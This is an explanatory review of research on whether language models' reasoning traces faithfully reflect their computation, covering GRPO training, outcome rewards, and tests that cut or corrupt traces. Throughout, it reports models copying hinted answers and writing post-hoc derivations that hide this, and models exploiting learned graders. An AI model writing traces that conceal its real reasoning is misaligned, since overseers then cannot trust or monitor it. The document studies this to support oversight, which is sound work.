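# Faithfulness and grounding of reasoning traces in language models during training

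## Reasoning traces, faithfulness and grounding: the terms and the training loop

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. The strongest current models usually write one before answering a hard question. It can range from three lines of arithmetic to tens of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) of attempts, checks and restarts. Readers tend to treat the trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, and faithfulness is the degree to which it is one. Grounding is the degree to which the steps of the trace are supported by the documents, image or premises they rely on. Both differ from the accuracy of the answer, and training that improves accuracy need not improve either.

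Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that widely used architectures perform a fixed depth of computation per token, so they cannot keep searching within a single pass for as long as a hard problem requires. Writing out steps avoids this limit by letting the model record a partial result, read it back and continue from there. This is a reason to expect some traces to affect the answer, but a particular trace may not, since a model may be able to answer an easy question without one and write it anyway.

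Outsiders often don't see this raw text. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish between the raw trace, the summary that a provider may release in its place, and the explanation in a user interface. A summary can omit the original's hedging and backtracking, or be more coherent than the original, so findings about raw traces do not necessarily apply to summaries.

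### How developers make a reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document every stage for one family of open models. They used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of selected data for "midtraining", then 50 or 100 billion more to train the models to handle long documents. They deliberately included reasoning traces in the midtraining data, so the models had already been trained on examples of them before the stage that trained them to reason.

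Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. Each example contains a question, a trace and an answer, and the model learns to assign high probability to each token of the trace and answer in turn, given the question. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's recipe, which used 9.01 million examples from public datasets. Several of those datasets contain traces from other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The model being trained therefore learns what reasoning looks like from text that describes, at best, how another model reached an answer.

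The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes its own traces and answers, an automatic check marks each answer, and an update makes the successful responses more likely. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, scores each response against others to the same question. In the reasoning stage of Rufus-Air, the model produced 16 responses per prompt from a pool of 121,161 prompts, and the reward for correctness was all or nothing. Most of those prompts asked for an answer in a box, which the checker compared with a reference answer typically five tokens long. The correctness check does not grade the steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the same choice for its R1-Zero model, whose reward depended on the final answer and on correct use of the tags around the reasoning, with no constraint on the reasoning itself. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024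 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this kind of outcome reward reinforces any trace that yields a correct answer.

Real pipelines are more complicated than this. R1-Zero skipped SFT, and Olmo 3 has a round of preference tuning between SFT and RLVR. *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds imitation followed by reinforcement in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, but R1 goes through both stages twice. R1 also received a small reward for keeping the trace in one language, so part of its reward did depend on the trace's text. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers can compare them to see how traces change over a run.

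### A worked example

Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and adds that a professor guessed 418. The model writes in its trace that 24 = 20 + 4, that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 78, and that 340 + 78 = 418. It answers 418 without mentioning the professor in the trace. The correct answer is 408, because 17 × 4 is 68.

The set-up is close to one in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, where Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic problems that came with a guess from "a Stanford professor". The guess was correct three times in four.

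Two explanations fit the text equally well. The model may have done the calculation, made a mistake on 17 × 4, and reached 418 by accident. Or it may have taken 418 from the prompt and written 78 because that value was needed to reach it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of the second kind. Researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote out a derivation ending in 4. Analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, generating an intermediate value of 0.8 because 0.8 would lead to 4.

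### Faithfulness, and what it is not

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and much later work uses this definition. Because faithfulness depends on the process as well as the text, the same words can be faithful in one run and unfaithful in another, as in the multiplication example.

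| What the model did | Trace | Answer | Valid steps? | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked it through and slipped | 340 + 78 | 418 | No | No | Yes |
| Copied the professor's guess | 340 + 78 | 418 | No | No | No |
| Worked it through properly | 340 + 68 | 408 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recalled 408, then wrote a derivation | 340 + 68 | 408 | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row also has a real counterpart. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly through something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When researchers asked how it had got the answer, its explanation was the school method of carrying digits. This explanation came after the answer, so it is not strictly a trace, but it shows that a model can describe the textbook method for a sum it computed another way.

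A trace's validity is separate from its faithfulness. Barez and colleagues list sound reasoning among their criteria for a faithful trace, but concede that it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. A trace that hid a mistake the model actually made would be less faithful.

A correct answer is also weak evidence that the written reasoning is valid or that the model followed it. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model computes a hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, without noting the change. Following the written steps literally would give the wrong answer, so the model reached the right one by some route it didn't write down. Such mismatches are common on hard problems. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, cite a 2024 benchmark on which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% for olympiad-level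 mathematics.

People most easily mistake plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a reader, for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A persuasive but false explanation may leave the judge worse off than no explanation. They also argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, since raters who understood the model would not need the explanation. They add that a system trained on human-written explanations learns plausibility first, with no guarantee that it learns faithfulness. The same concern applies to SFT on example traces.

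They also want faithfulness to be treated as a matter of degree. Every explanation leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find some input where it departs from the model's computation. The useful question is how faithful traces are, and on which tasks and inputs.

According to Lee and Hockenmaier, "faithfulness" in this literature most often means consistency with the question and the earlier steps. That property is closer to grounding, and a paper can report high faithfulness in this sense without having examined the model's process.

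### Grounding in documents, images and premises

Grounding has three main uses, which differ in where the support comes from.

- **Documents.** Many systems retrieve passages and have the model answer from them, often with citations. If a passage gives Buddy Rich's birthplace as New York, a step that puts it in Chicago is ungrounded.
- **Images.** A step that describes a picture needs support in the picture. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system registers a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace reports no obstacles ahead. That report is ungrounded, and it is unfaithful too, because it sends engineers looking for the wrong fault.
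- **Stated premises.** Here the support comes from the facts and numbers in the question. A trace that copies 24 as 42 has lost its grounding in the first line.

The slip 17 × 4 = 78 is harder to classify because its inputs come from the question but do not support the result. Lee and Hockenmaier would call it invalid and use "grounded" only for agreement with information explicit in the question or evidence. For them, a step dating Einstein's death to 1965 is ungrounded if the question gives 1955, and invalid if earlier steps say that he was born in 1879 and died at 76. Some evaluations use a single model to judge both groundedness and validity, so a reported grounding score may reflect both.

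A grounded trace can be unfaithful. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for Germany's capital. A model that has "Berlin" stored from training can write the answer, then find a passage that agrees and cite it. The citation supports the claim but had no part in producing it. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested a model that correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When they pasted four words of the model's own sentence into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary instead. Citations moved to the passage with the pasted words for between 9% and 15% of the model's cited sentences across three question sets built on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set built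 from web pages.

A trace can also be faithful without being grounded. If the model misreads 24 as 42, multiplies correctly and answers 714, the trace may accurately describe the model's calculation, even though the question gave a different number.

### Two routes from prompt to answer

A simple causal picture, which Jia and colleagues use, helps to keep these cases apart. Call the prompt P, the trace C and the answer A. Information can travel through the trace, P → C → A, or directly, P → A. Both routes are open, because a model writing its answer can read the prompt as well as the trace. The direct route is a shortcut. Jia and colleagues ask three things of a faithful trace:

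- **Sufficiency:** the trace determines the answer. This fails alone if the trace stops at "the product is either 408 or 418" and the model picks one at random. Nothing in the prompt tips the choice, and a trace with two other candidates would have led to a different answer.
- **Completeness:** the trace contains all the prompt information that matters to the answer. Imagine a hundred runs whose traces all end in 408. The model answers 408 in ninety-five and 418 in five, and those five are the only ones where the prompt included the professor's guess. The traces predict nearly every answer, and rewriting them to end in 508 would change the answers, but only the prompt accounts for the five.
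- **Necessity:** the answer depends causally on the trace. This fails alone when the model recalls 408 and then writes a correct derivation. A reader could get the answer from the trace, with nothing missing, but someone who corrupted the trace would find that the model still answered 408.

Jia and colleagues call the three logically independent, which is slightly too strong. If a trace fully determines the answer, the prompt adds no further information, so completeness can fail alone only when sufficiency is slightly less than perfect.

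The picture also misses a kind of omission. When the professor's 418 enters the derivation as a false 78, the influence runs through the trace and the trace fully determines the answer, so there is no shortcut to detect. Yet the trace leaves out the reason for the error. It therefore fails the stricter standard of completeness set by Barez and colleagues, which requires a trace to disclose every critical cause of the conclusion.

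### Monitorability, and who needs which property

Monitorability is how well an observer can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from its trace. It depends on the observer as much as on the text. A monitor that has the prompt may notice that the slip produces exactly the professor's number and flag the answer as copied, even though the trace is unfaithful. A faithful trace may be too technical for the monitor to judge. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's analysis of its security flaws, and the reference answer. The jury's grades matched human grades 42% of the time, while marking every analysis correct would have matched 53% of the time. Altering an internal signal tied to one of the stated reasoning steps changed 15 of 59 verdicts, while random alterations changed between 5 and 11. That difference is of borderline statistical significance,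 so the study is much better evidence that the monitor failed than that the traces were faithful.

Users mostly want to know whether to rely on an answer, and grounding is the property they can check themselves by opening the source. In a fact-checking study in Sun's (2026) *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants generally regarded the evidence as the most reliable information they were shown. Faithfulness matters to users when the reasons affect their decision, for example when a medical recommendation rests on a spurious correlation that the trace omits. Monitorability protects users indirectly, through whoever monitors the system.

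Auditors need faithfulness to explain why a system behaved as it did, and grounding to establish whether its claims have support. They also need monitorability if they must screen thousands of traces. Many researchers already assume that traces are faithful. Barez and colleagues had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and it judged that 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 on medical AI, relied on the trace as an account of a model's computation.

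Trainers care about what a model has learned from the reward. In Jia and colleagues' arithmetic task, a model that always copies the professor gets the reward three times in four without learning to multiply. A faithful trace would reveal the copying, and a monitorable one would let an automatic check detect it during training. Grounding matters for a similar reason, since an outcome reward is the same for a lucky answer as for one the evidence supports.

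## Why rewarding only the answer leaves the reasoning unconstrained

An outcome reward is one number for a whole response, but training adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens. The training algorithm has to spread that number over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and what the model can learn about reasoning from the reward depends on how the algorithm spreads it.

### One GRPO update

GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). With an automatic answer check, one update works like this:

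1. The model writes a group of responses to the same question. The group size was 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 for the R1-Zero model in *DeepSeek-R1*.
2. The checker gives each response a reward *r*, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, *A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.
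4. Every token in the response receives that same advantage, in the trace as well as in the answer.
5. The algorithm changes the model's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more likely in that context, and tokens with a negative one less likely. Clipping and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model keep the change small.

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches the model nothing.

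Suppose the model writes eight responses to the prompt that asks for 17 × 24 and mentions the professor's guess of 418. Four of them reach 408.

| Responses | Trace | Answer | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 340 + 68 = 408 | 408 | +1 |
| 1 | 350 + 58 = 408 | 408 | +1 |
| 1 | "A bit over 400, and it ends in 8" | 408 | +1 |
| 1 | 340 + 68 = 408, then a copying error | 418 | −1 |
| 3 | 340 + 78 = 418 | 418 | −1 |

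The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so correct responses get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones get −1. Two of the correct responses reached 408 by luck. One contains two mistakes that cancel out, and the other makes an estimate that fits 418 just as well. The false step 17 × 20 = 350 gets the same advantage as the true step 17 × 20 = 340 in the sound derivations. The response that worked out 408 and then miscopied it gets −1 on every line, including the correct ones. The formula in *DeepSeekMath* makes this worse because it averages over the tokens of each response, which gives each token of a one-line guess more weight than each token of a full derivation.

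This kind of luck also occurs in practice. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a model that misread the picture in a physics problem about magnets but still chose the correct option. The model mistook two facing south poles for a north and a south pole, and concluded that they attract. Because the chosen option was correct, a check of only the answer would have rewarded the response despite the misreading.

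Developers could grade the reasoning steps instead, and *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which a second model scores each step. The DeepSeek team chose not to use learned graders for R1-Zero's reasoning because they had found that models learn to exploit them during large-scale training, and that retraining the graders takes a lot of compute. The team left the reasoning unconstrained partly to avoid these problems.

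Credit is also less uniform than step 4 suggests, because responses in a group often begin the same way. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that the algorithm in effect scores a shared opening by the average reward of the responses that begin with it. In the example, six responses open with the true step 17 × 20 = 340. Three of them continue with the correct 68, and two of those succeed, so that step has an average advantage of +1/3. The other three continue with 78 and all fail, for an average of −1. These scores separate the good step from the bad one, but the true opening gets −1/3 because four of its six responses fail, while both lucky openings get +1. Averages from a group of eight are noisy. The case for outcome rewards starts from the fact that, over many groups, each opening's average approaches its real success rate.

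### Lucky guesses and faltered reasoning

*FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts responses by whether the reasoning is faithful and whether the answer is correct. It calls reasoning "faithful" when the steps rest on the evidence the question requires, which is closer to grounding. Applied loosely to the example, this scheme counts the two sound derivations as faithful and correct, the cancelling errors and the estimate as lucky guesses, the miscopied answer as "faltered" reasoning, and the last three responses as neither faithful nor correct.

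They argue that outcome rewards push the wrong way on both mixed sets. In their notation, the expected update is roughly

∇P(faithful and correct) + ∇P(lucky) − ∇P(faltered),

where ∇P stands for the change in the weights that would make a set of responses more likely. They call the middle term noise and the last one damage. An update that served faithfulness would contain neither.

How much this matters depends on how many responses fall into the mixed sets. Gui and colleagues had a judge model identify traces from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that used all the evidence needed for a question requiring several linked facts. Of 10,288 such traces, 72.9% ended in the correct answer. The other 27% are candidates for the faltered set, though some may have used the right evidence and reasoned badly from it. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's theory, which elsewhere assumes that using all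 the evidence guarantees a correct answer and, taken strictly, would leave no faltered responses to protect.

They also argue that rewarding only correctness encourages guessing. On a question that has an answer, "I don't know" receives no reward, while any attempt has some chance of being right. Training therefore pushes the refusal rate on such questions towards zero, even when the model has no real basis for an answer. Adding unanswerable questions, where refusing is rewarded, should weaken this effect to the extent that the model can tell them from answerable ones.

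### When accuracy rises and the trace stays idle

Rewarding only the answer can credit bad steps and deny credit to good ones. Even when every step is correct, the model may not use the trace to reach its answer. The update reinforces the answer tokens along with the trace, so the model may just get better at going straight from the question to the answer.

Rewarding only the answer is most likely to leave the reasoning unconstrained when the model can learn the task without writing anything. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, once with traces and once, as a control, with a prompt that made it answer immediately. They scored the final traces on two measures. Causal importance (CIR) is how much cutting the trace short changes the model's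 probability for its answer. Sufficiency (SR) is whether a second model reaches the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and question together. On tasks where the traces scored low on both measures, the model trained with traces finished about 5 points below the control. On tasks where they scored high on either, it finished 18 points above. The control run shows that the low-scoring tasks did not require a trace. The evidence that the model also ignored the traces it wrote comes from the causal measure.

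Copying a cue can have the same effect if the cue is right often enough. In Jia and colleagues' arithmetic task, the professor's guess was right three times in four. Suppose four of eight responses copy the guess and the other four do the multiplication, getting it right half the time. Copying has an advantage of +0.58 when the professor is right and six responses succeed, and −0.58 when the professor is wrong and two succeed. Over many problems, copying averages +0.29 and calculating −0.29, so training makes copying more common and accuracy rises from 62.5% towards 75%. The traces can still show multiplication throughout, because the model gets no reward for mentioning the professor. If the model's own arithmetic were right nine times in ten, calculating would have a slight advantage instead.

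Models can also take shortcuts that nobody planted. On a task that involved rotating and cropping matrices, Yu and colleagues found that accuracy could improve while traces shrank to general plans with no intermediate matrices. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for models that learn to judge which of two responses is better. When these models were trained on the verdict alone, accuracy held up, but their written rationales drifted towards remarks on style and unsupported claims that one response was more correct.

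All of this depends on the model being able to answer directly from the prompt. When the prompt and the trace each contain what the answer requires, the reward is the same whichever the model uses. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple check on whether a trace adds anything, which is to give a fixed model the question with and without the trace. The paper calls the difference in success rate "uplift". If the fixed model gets 17 × 24 right 60% of the time without the trace and 65% of the time with it, the uplift is 5 percentage points. Uplift measures how useful the trace is to this separate model, and the model that wrote the trace may have used it more or less.

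Accuracy can rise because the model more often finishes within the test's token limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates three kinds of gain: finishing within the limit, answering correctly more often on problems the original model could sometimes solve, and solving problems it could not solve. Only the third is evidence of a new ability.

### When the reward should favour traces that matter

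The opposing argument is that rewarding only the answer does constrain the reasoning when a task is too hard to do without writing. Suppose a model cannot multiply two eight-digit numbers without written steps. A response whose trace doesn't contribute to the calculation will almost always fail, while one whose trace carries the partial products forward has a chance. The reward then depends on whether the trace helps produce the answer, even though nobody grades the trace itself.

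Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, turn a related idea into a theorem. Let α be the chance that a sound trace leads to a correct answer, β the same chance for an unsound trace, *p* the share of traces that are sound, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are:

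- sound traces: (1 − *p*)(α − β) / σ
- unsound traces: −*p*(α − β) / σ

If α is greater than β, sound traces become more common. For example, among the eight responses to 17 × 24, two of the three sound traces reach 408, so α is 2/3, and two of the five unsound traces do, so β is 2/5. With *p* = 3/8 and σ = 1/2, sound traces average +1/3 and unsound ones −1/5. Lucky guesses still get +1, but unsound traces fail more often than sound ones, so training favors sound traces on average.

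By the theorem, if the model gets the answer right whatever it writes, α equals β and training puts no pressure on the trace. If copying the professor works better than calculating, β exceeds α and training favours the unsound trace. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail in this way when a bias from pretraining happens to produce right answers. After 180 steps of their own training run, nearly all the answers to the easier questions were right, but a judge model still found flawed reasoning in a substantial fraction of the correct responses. That fits the mechanism, since a group with no wrong answers produces no update.

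A more basic limit is that the theorem is about soundness, so training could fill traces with valid steps that the model never uses. The guarantee in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) is narrower still and doesn't cover the reasoning. The paper proves only that GRPO raises the probability of a correct answer above the reference model's.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that outcome rewards can select a reasoning strategy. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function and an output string, and asked for two inputs that would produce it. The model could work backwards through the function or guess whole strings one after another. They argue that a token earns credit, on average, when it raises the chance of a correct solution, and that working backwards does this better because each step rules out many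 candidates at once. After outcome-only training, 85% of traces on problems like the training ones worked backwards. But the share fell below half on three harder sets of problems, and accuracy fell to 6% on functions that changed the length of the string.

A model may also need to write something before answering without needing the content of what it writes. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) inserted irrelevant filler, such as lists of animals, before the answer, and accuracy on simple synthetic tasks rose by up to 13 percentage points in some models. Filler helped less than ordinary reasoning, so this result weakens the argument from hard tasks but does not overturn it.

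### What each view predicts for a training run

If outcome rewards don't make a model use its reasoning traces, accuracy should rise during training while cutting or corrupting a trace changes the answer no more often than before. A control model trained without traces should be nearly as accurate. The model should also copy reliable cues more often without mentioning them in its traces, and traces that end in correct answers should still contain flawed steps.

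If outcome rewards select for traces that affect the answer, answers should depend more on the trace as accuracy rises, and the control run should fall behind. Errors should also become rarer in traces that reach the right answer, but this alone would be weak evidence, because it would show only that the reasoning is sound, not that the answer depends on it.

Both patterns could appear in one run on different tasks, so an average over tasks may hide them. Comparing tasks the model can learn to do without writing a trace to tasks that require one would be more useful. Yu and colleagues found that traces improved reliably on both of their measures only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. This fits the distinction if the largest gains came on tasks that needed a trace.

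The two views differ most on β, the success rate of unsound traces. Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training as spurious routes to the answer become less common, which would strengthen the pressure towards sound reasoning. But if training also strengthens the direct route, β should rise, because the model will increasingly get the answer right whatever it writes in the trace. On a task of moderate difficulty, reliance on the trace could then grow early in the run and shrink later while accuracy stays high. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not reveal this change.

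## Tests that cut, replace or corrupt the trace

A researcher can test whether an answer depends on its trace by changing the trace and asking the model to answer again. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four such tests, and many later tests are variants of them. They mainly tested a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its traces averaged four sentences, far shorter than those of current reasoning models.

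| Test | What goes in | What is compared | Reading of the trace it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | The question and the first few sentences of the trace, from none to all | The early answer and the answer after the full trace | The model had settled on its answer before it finished writing |
| Inserted mistake | The trace up to one sentence, with another model's erroneous version of that sentence; the model continues from there | The new answer and the original answer | The model ignores the content of the trace |
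| Filler tokens | A run of dots in place of the trace | Accuracy with dots and accuracy without them | Extra tokens help by allowing more computation, whatever they contain |
| Paraphrase | Another model's rewording of the opening of the trace; the original model continues from there | Accuracy with the original and the reworded opening | The exact wording carries information that a reader would miss |

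For the trace that ends in 340 + 78 = 418, an early-answering test might stop after 17 × 20 = 340 and ask for the answer. If the model already answers 418, it didn't need the remaining lines. A mistake test might change 340 to 360 and let the model continue. A model that relies on its trace should then reach 438, while one that is copying the professor should still answer 418.

Lanham and colleagues summarised the first two tests as an "area over the curve", roughly the share of answers that differ from the original, averaged over the points where they cut or corrupted the trace. For early answering, it ranged from 0.44 on algebra problems to 0.02 on easy science questions. For inserted mistakes, the same two tasks scored 0.52 and 0.07. Replacing the trace with dots did not raise accuracy and paraphrasing it barely lowered accuracy, so neither extra computation nor information hidden in the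 wording seemed to explain why traces helped this model. Baherwani and colleagues later found that irrelevant text did produce gains in some models, so the filler result does not hold everywhere.

Models also didn't always depend most on the trace where it helped most. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, traces raised accuracy by only one point, but the task had the second-highest early-answering score. This can happen because a model can follow its trace to a wrong answer.

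### Causal importance, worked through

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects. The probability of an answer can fall from 0.95 to 0.55 while it remains the model's first choice. The CIR measure from Yu and colleagues uses the probability itself. Let *y* be the model's answer, *T* the number of tokens in the trace, *p*ₖ the model's probability for *y* given the question and the first *k* tokens, and *p*_T its probability given the whole trace. Then

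CIR = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T), summed over *k* = 1 to *T*.

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, where "yes" means the answer is *y*:

JS(*p*, *q*) = H((*p* + *q*)/2) − (H(*p*) + H(*q*))/2,

with H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and at most 1 bit.

The table applies the formula to two imagined runs with the same text, with cuts after each step instead of each token. In the first run, the model works through the multiplication and makes a mistake. In the second, it has already taken 418 from the professor.

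| Trace up to | Slip: probability of 418 | Slip: JS | Copy: probability of 418 | Copy: JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 = 20 + 4 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.0013 |
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.0003 |
| 17 × 4 = 78 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 340 + 78 = 418 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| **CIR (average)** | | **0.37** | | **0.0004** |

Because CIR is an average over the whole trace, it also depends on when the answer becomes clear. Suppose the probabilities were 0.05, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95, because the model finished the calculation in the second step and spent the remaining steps checking it. CIR would fall to 0.18, although the answer still depended on the calculation. A model that learns to check its work at length could therefore get a lower CIR without relying any less on its reasoning.

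Another problem, as Mendi and Bent (2026) warn in *Why2Speak*, is that probability-based measures saturate when a model's decisions are confident. A rise in probability from 0.99 to 0.9999 multiplies the odds by about a hundred, but the divergence between the two distributions is less than 0.005 bits.

### Testing one step at a time

Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use logits instead, which are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. They corrupt one step, for example by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, and delete everything after it. They then measure the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest logit of any other token, divided by the typical spread of that model's logits. The score for the step is

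100 × (clean margin − corrupted margin) / |clean margin|.

A score of 100 means the correct answer lost its whole lead, and a negative score means its lead grew. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 96.7, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B 96.1 and Gemma-2-9B 61.5. On a logic task about invented categories, they averaged 20.6, 84.3 and −52.5, although all three were at least 99% accurate. Ye and colleagues interpret Gemma's negative score as a sign that the model wrote its reasoning to justify an answer it already had. That may be right, but the correct answer's lead grew by about half when the trace was damaged, so the intact trace was still affecting the answer by making the correct one less likely.

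Ye and colleagues also report that a step's influence peaks 70–85% of the way through the trace and then fades, but the peaks they list range from five-eighths of the way through to the last step, where both Llama and DeepSeek-Coder peaked on the logic task. They acknowledge that their design can't distinguish a step the model ignores from one that comes after earlier steps have already determined the answer. The test also uses only the first token of an answer, so on a model that writes numbers one digit at a time, it could not distinguish 408 from 418.

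In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) delete only one sentence of the trace at a time. For Kimi-K2.5 on GSM8K, writing steps raised accuracy from 2% to 96%, yet deleting any one sentence changed the answer only about 1% of the time. They call this "scaffolding" and conclude that the structure of the trace helps while its content does not. A simpler explanation is that the trace repeats itself. Deleting the line 17 × 4 = 68, for example, loses nothing if the next line contains 340 + 68. Single-sentence deletions therefore cannot show that content is unimportant when the trace states it twice.

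### Four metrics that disagree

*CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines four metrics, all between 0 and 1. The table shows two models' scores on ARC-Easy before any training to improve faithfulness. Lanham and colleagues used the same set of easy science questions.

| Metric | Change to the input | What it records | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Dots replace the trace | Share of answers that change | 0.042 | 0.542 |
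| Early answering | The trace stops after each sentence in turn | Area over the curve | 0.029 | 0.021 |
| Controlled indirect effect | A trace for a different answer replaces the original | Share of answers that change | 0.962 | 0.886 |
| Controlled direct effect | An altered question replaces the original, with the trace unchanged | Share of answers that change | 0.358 | 0.404 |

High values on the first three count as faithful. A high controlled direct effect counts against faithfulness, because it suggests a shortcut.

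Llama hardly uses its trace by the first two metrics, but almost always follows it by the third. Both can be true because the model can answer these questions without a trace, but usually adopts the conclusion of a different trace when given one. This doesn't prove that it uses the steps, because if the substitute trace states its conclusion, the model could copy the answer from there.

Qwen nearly always kept its answer when the trace stopped early, but changed it more than half the time when dots replaced the trace. The dots themselves may have disrupted the model.

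### How an intervention can mislead

Many edits produce text that the model would never write. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, insert confident assertions of wrong answers into traces and acknowledge that no model does this spontaneously. They defend the test as a stand-in for wrong steps that come from outside, such as a faulty tool output or a malicious document. The test is less informative about how the model treats its own reasoning. Ye and colleagues reduce the problem by discarding corrupted steps to which the model assigns too low a probability. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) compares how models continue damaged openings that they wrote themselves and ones that another model wrote.

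Models also correct errors without mentioning them. Jia and Mu altered one step of a correct trace from Gemma-2-9B, deleted the steps after it and made the model continue. On GSM8K, the model followed the error to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and explicitly corrected it 1.6% of the time. In the other 94.5%, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. Jia and Mu call this "silent bypass" and take it as evidence that the written steps did not determine the answer. But the model would also do this if it replaced only the wrong value, for example using 68 where the trace said 78, and relied on every other line.

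Their data also show that bypass is hard to separate from correction. The share of non-failing continuations labelled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions given to the judge model. The share that ended in a wrong answer did not depend on those instructions, so it is the safer figure to use. It rose to 41% on BBH, a collection of harder reasoning puzzles. The type of edit also affects this share, although Jia and Mu attribute nearly all such variation to difficulty. On multistep arithmetic from BBH, false statements in words led to a wrong answer at most 24% of the time, while altered numbers did so 64.5% of the time.

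A model can also reach an answer in two ways, each sufficient on its own, as when it both recalls that 17 × 24 is 408 and works it out in the trace. Removing either one would leave the answer unchanged, even if the model normally uses both. A low score in this case means that the model didn't need the trace, but the trace may still have contributed to the answer.

The opposite error occurs when a model responds to the presence of reasoning text rather than its content. Mendi and Bent asked Qwen3-8B when to speak up in a group conversation. At moments that called for silence, it wrongly interrupted 99% of the time when it answered directly and 23% of the time when it reasoned first. Deleting its reasoning would therefore change many decisions, partly by switching the model into a direct-answer mode.

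Some high scores on these tests may not reflect reasoning. Basu and Chakraborty report that deleting one sentence from o4-mini's trace changed its verdict on whether a film review was positive or negative 88% of the time. Keeping only a single sentence recovered the original verdict just 1.6% of the time. A coin toss would recover it about half the time, so the test may have counted replies with no usable verdict as changed answers. Basu and Chakraborty treat these scores as evidence of genuine reasoning.

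### A control for content

Deleting a trace removes both its content and its format, so a changed answer could come from losing either. Mendi and Bent separate the two effects by comparing the complete trace with a truncated version and with neutral filler. The filler should be as long as the original trace and sit inside the same tags.

Suppose a model has answered 100 questions with full traces. It gives the same answer to 90 of them with only the first half of each trace, to 60 when neutral text replaces that half, and to 65 with no trace. The half trace and the neutral text have the same length and format, so the difference of 30 answers is an estimate of what the content contributed. If the model had kept 88 answers with the neutral text, nearly all the benefit of the half trace over no trace would have come from having some text there.

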